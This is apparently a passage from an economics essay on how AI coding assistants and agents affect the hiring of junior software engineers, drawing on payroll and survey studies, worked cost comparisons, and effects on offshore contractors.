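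Finally, ADP's clients do not represent all employers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Most of that difference comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, a group that includes software companies, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. ADP's unrepresentative client base is therefore less of a problem for findings about engineers than for findings about young workers as a whole.

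Remote work is another possible cause, because firms may find it harder to train new staff they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler, as summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found that remote work could account for the fall in the junior share of hires in AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on payroll records and still found a link with AI. The results may differ partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job. The dispute matters for software engineers because they can usually work remotely.

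### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If firms hire fewer young engineers, more graduates might be out of work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to look for a rise in unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market and unemployment among them is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

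Unemployment among these graduates did not jump compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

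Unemployment among new graduates nevertheless rose 1.6 points in the three years to early 2026, reaching 5.6 percent, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. A gradual rise would not show up as a jump in one summer.

Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the job market for graduates, but weak evidence about junior engineers. If 5 percent of graduates looked for software jobs and a fifth of them ended up unemployed because firms no longer hired them, the unemployment rate for all graduates would rise by only one percentage point, which a survey with few young graduates could miss. The rate would not rise at all if they took jobs as sales assistants or accounts clerks instead. Both studies can therefore be right, because ADP's records show who works as a developer, while the unemployment rate counts only people with no work of any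 kind.

### Why juniors lose out although AI helps them most

Experiments have generally found that novices gain the most from AI on a single task, but their gain in speed lowers the number of juniors a firm needs unless it also adds senior time. A senior engineer still has to specify a junior's tickets and review her changes, and the assistant doesn't shorten that work. A senior who has 15 hours a week for this and spends 45 minutes on each ticket can handle 20 tickets. If a junior takes six hours to write a change, the firm needs three juniors to complete those 20 tickets. If an assistant doubles their speed, it needs one and a half.

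Coding agents change the calculation again, because the senior can give the ticket to an agent herself. The table compares the options for a ticket that would take her four hours by hand and a junior six. The senior costs $160 an hour and the junior $80. As in the earlier examples, the agent uses $10 of tokens and succeeds 70 percent of the time. When it fails, whoever was directing it does the ticket by hand.

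| Who does the ticket | Senior's hours | Junior's hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior by hand | 0.75 | 6 | $600 |
| Junior with an assistant that doubles her speed | 0.75 | 3 | $360 |
| Junior with an agent | 0.75 | 2.55 | $334 |
| Senior with an agent | 1.95 | 0 | $322 |

Every option with AI at least halves the junior's hours. A senior with an agent and a junior with an agent cost almost the same, so the choice between them depends on how busy the senior is. A firm whose seniors are overloaded has a reason to keep hiring juniors and give them agents, since that takes less than half as much of the senior's time. Better agents weaken this reason, because at a success rate of 90 percent the senior with an agent costs $194 a ticket and the junior with an agent $238.

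The table covers only tickets, and senior engineers do much else. Raymond and Dillon think this is the main difference between junior and senior jobs. Juniors in code-heavy roles mostly do separate pieces of work that somebody else can easily specify and check. Experienced engineers combine coding with system design, judgement and responsibility for the result, so a firm still needs them when a tool does the coding.

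Payroll records offer some support for this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude use to separate occupations in which users mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they mostly work with the model. Young workers' employment fell where users handed over more of their tasks, and this link weakened steadily with age. They found no such fall in occupations where users mostly worked with the model, and employment among workers over 40 grew faster there. These are correlations, but interest rates or the pandemic would not obviously produce this pattern.

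Any slowdown in hiring would hurt juniors, with or without AI, because they don't yet have a job to keep. But a general slowdown cannot fully explain their losses, since young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind others of the same age. Raymond and Dillon likewise found that juniors lost ground in code-heavy roles but not in other technical ones.

### Where the next senior engineers will come from

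A firm that stops hiring juniors to do tickets saves money immediately, but the shortage of seniors appears only years later. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, experienced software engineers were on average 8.7 years past their bachelor's degree. A 2024 graduate who never found a software job would otherwise have reached that level of experience around 2033.

In a hypothetical country with 1,000 experienced engineers, 40 leave the profession each year and 50 juniors, each with about five years' practice, become experienced engineers. If firms cut junior hiring by 40 percent, the number of juniors moving up stays at 50 a year for five years, then falls to 30. Fifteen years after the cut, the country has 950 experienced engineers instead of 1,150. The 40 percent is Raymond and Dillon's estimate for large firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, so the cut across the whole market is probably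 smaller.

The fall in computer science enrolment would add to the shortage about four years later, because a student who chose another subject in 2026 would have graduated around 2030. If many students avoid computing because junior jobs are scarce now, firms that want juniors again in 2030 will have fewer to choose from. Smaller graduating classes would also mean less competition for the remaining junior posts, so unemployment among computing graduates could stay low while the profession shrinks.

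Whether the shortage matters depends on what agents can do by then. If they can specify and check routine tickets as well as write the code, firms will need fewer experienced engineers and may not need the juniors they never trained. If they can't, experienced engineers' pay will rise, and firms will have a stronger reason to train beginners. Raymond and Dillon also expect that a lack of senior engineers could push firms back towards hiring juniors. However, a firm that starts hiring juniors again in 2032 will wait years for them to gain experience.

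Firms have little reason to prevent this, because the engineers they train may leave. But firms with Copilot kept filling posts for experienced engineers from within while hiring fewer people from outside, which suggests that they value engineers who already know their programs. A firm that wants such engineers in eight years has to hire some engineers now, even if agents could do their tickets more cheaply.

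Many firms still hire junior engineers. Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that juniors make up 45 percent of hires in code-heavy roles after firms adopt Copilot, down from 57 percent before. In roles with less coding, the estimated effects on junior hiring were positive but imprecise. A new graduate may have a better chance of being hired in infrastructure or systems engineering than on a team that mostly writes code. In the payroll records, about 30 percent of the most exposed occupations added young workers, compared with 60 percent of the least exposed.

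Small and young companies are missing from or underrepresented in both studies. Raymond and Dillon think such firms might respond to cheaper software by building more of it and hiring more engineers. New firms could also hire fewer engineers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams.

### Contractors and offshore teams

Many firms send tickets to contractors or to their own teams in countries with lower pay. These tickets tend to be routine, because a firm can only send away work that it can describe clearly. AI could therefore replace these engineers first. But it could also make cheaper engineers more attractive to firms, by helping them understand unfamiliar programs and reducing language difficulties.

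Raymond and Dillon tested this on India, the most common offshore location, where 58 percent of the firms in their sample employed technical workers in 2021 and 2022. They found no evidence that Copilot shifted hiring there. A year after a review, technical hiring was about 6 percent lower in India and 3 percent lower in firms' home countries, but the margins of error are too large to establish a difference. The India estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 36 percent.

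These figures also cover only the multinational firms' own employees, and the sample has no firms with headquarters in Asia. It therefore leaves out the large Indian IT services companies, which employ engineers and sell their work to foreign clients. A client that cuts back on ticket work can order less from such a company without dismissing anyone or reducing its own hiring. The loss would appear first in the services company's graduate hiring. The main results of the American payroll study also leave out contractors, because they cover only full-time employees.

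Offshore engineers' low pay reduces the saving from agents, but it does not protect them if the client uses the agent. Suppose an offshore engineer costs $25 an hour and needs four hours for a ticket, and a senior engineer at the client, who costs $160 an hour, spends 45 minutes specifying the ticket and reviewing the change. The ticket costs $220, including $100 for the offshore engineer. Now suppose the client tries an agent first, the agent succeeds on 70 percent of tickets, and the client sends only the failures offshore, with another half-hour review for each. The average cost falls 16 percent to about $184, including about $10 for the agent, and the offshore engineer gets three of every ten tickets she used to get.

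The services company can respond by using agents itself. If the client pays by the hour, each hour an agent saves reduces the company's income, so it has little reason to adopt them quickly. If the client pays a fixed price per ticket, the company keeps the savings until a competitor offers a lower price. In both cases, each ticket takes fewer engineer hours, and a company that mostly handles routine tickets has little other work for its staff unless clients order more software.
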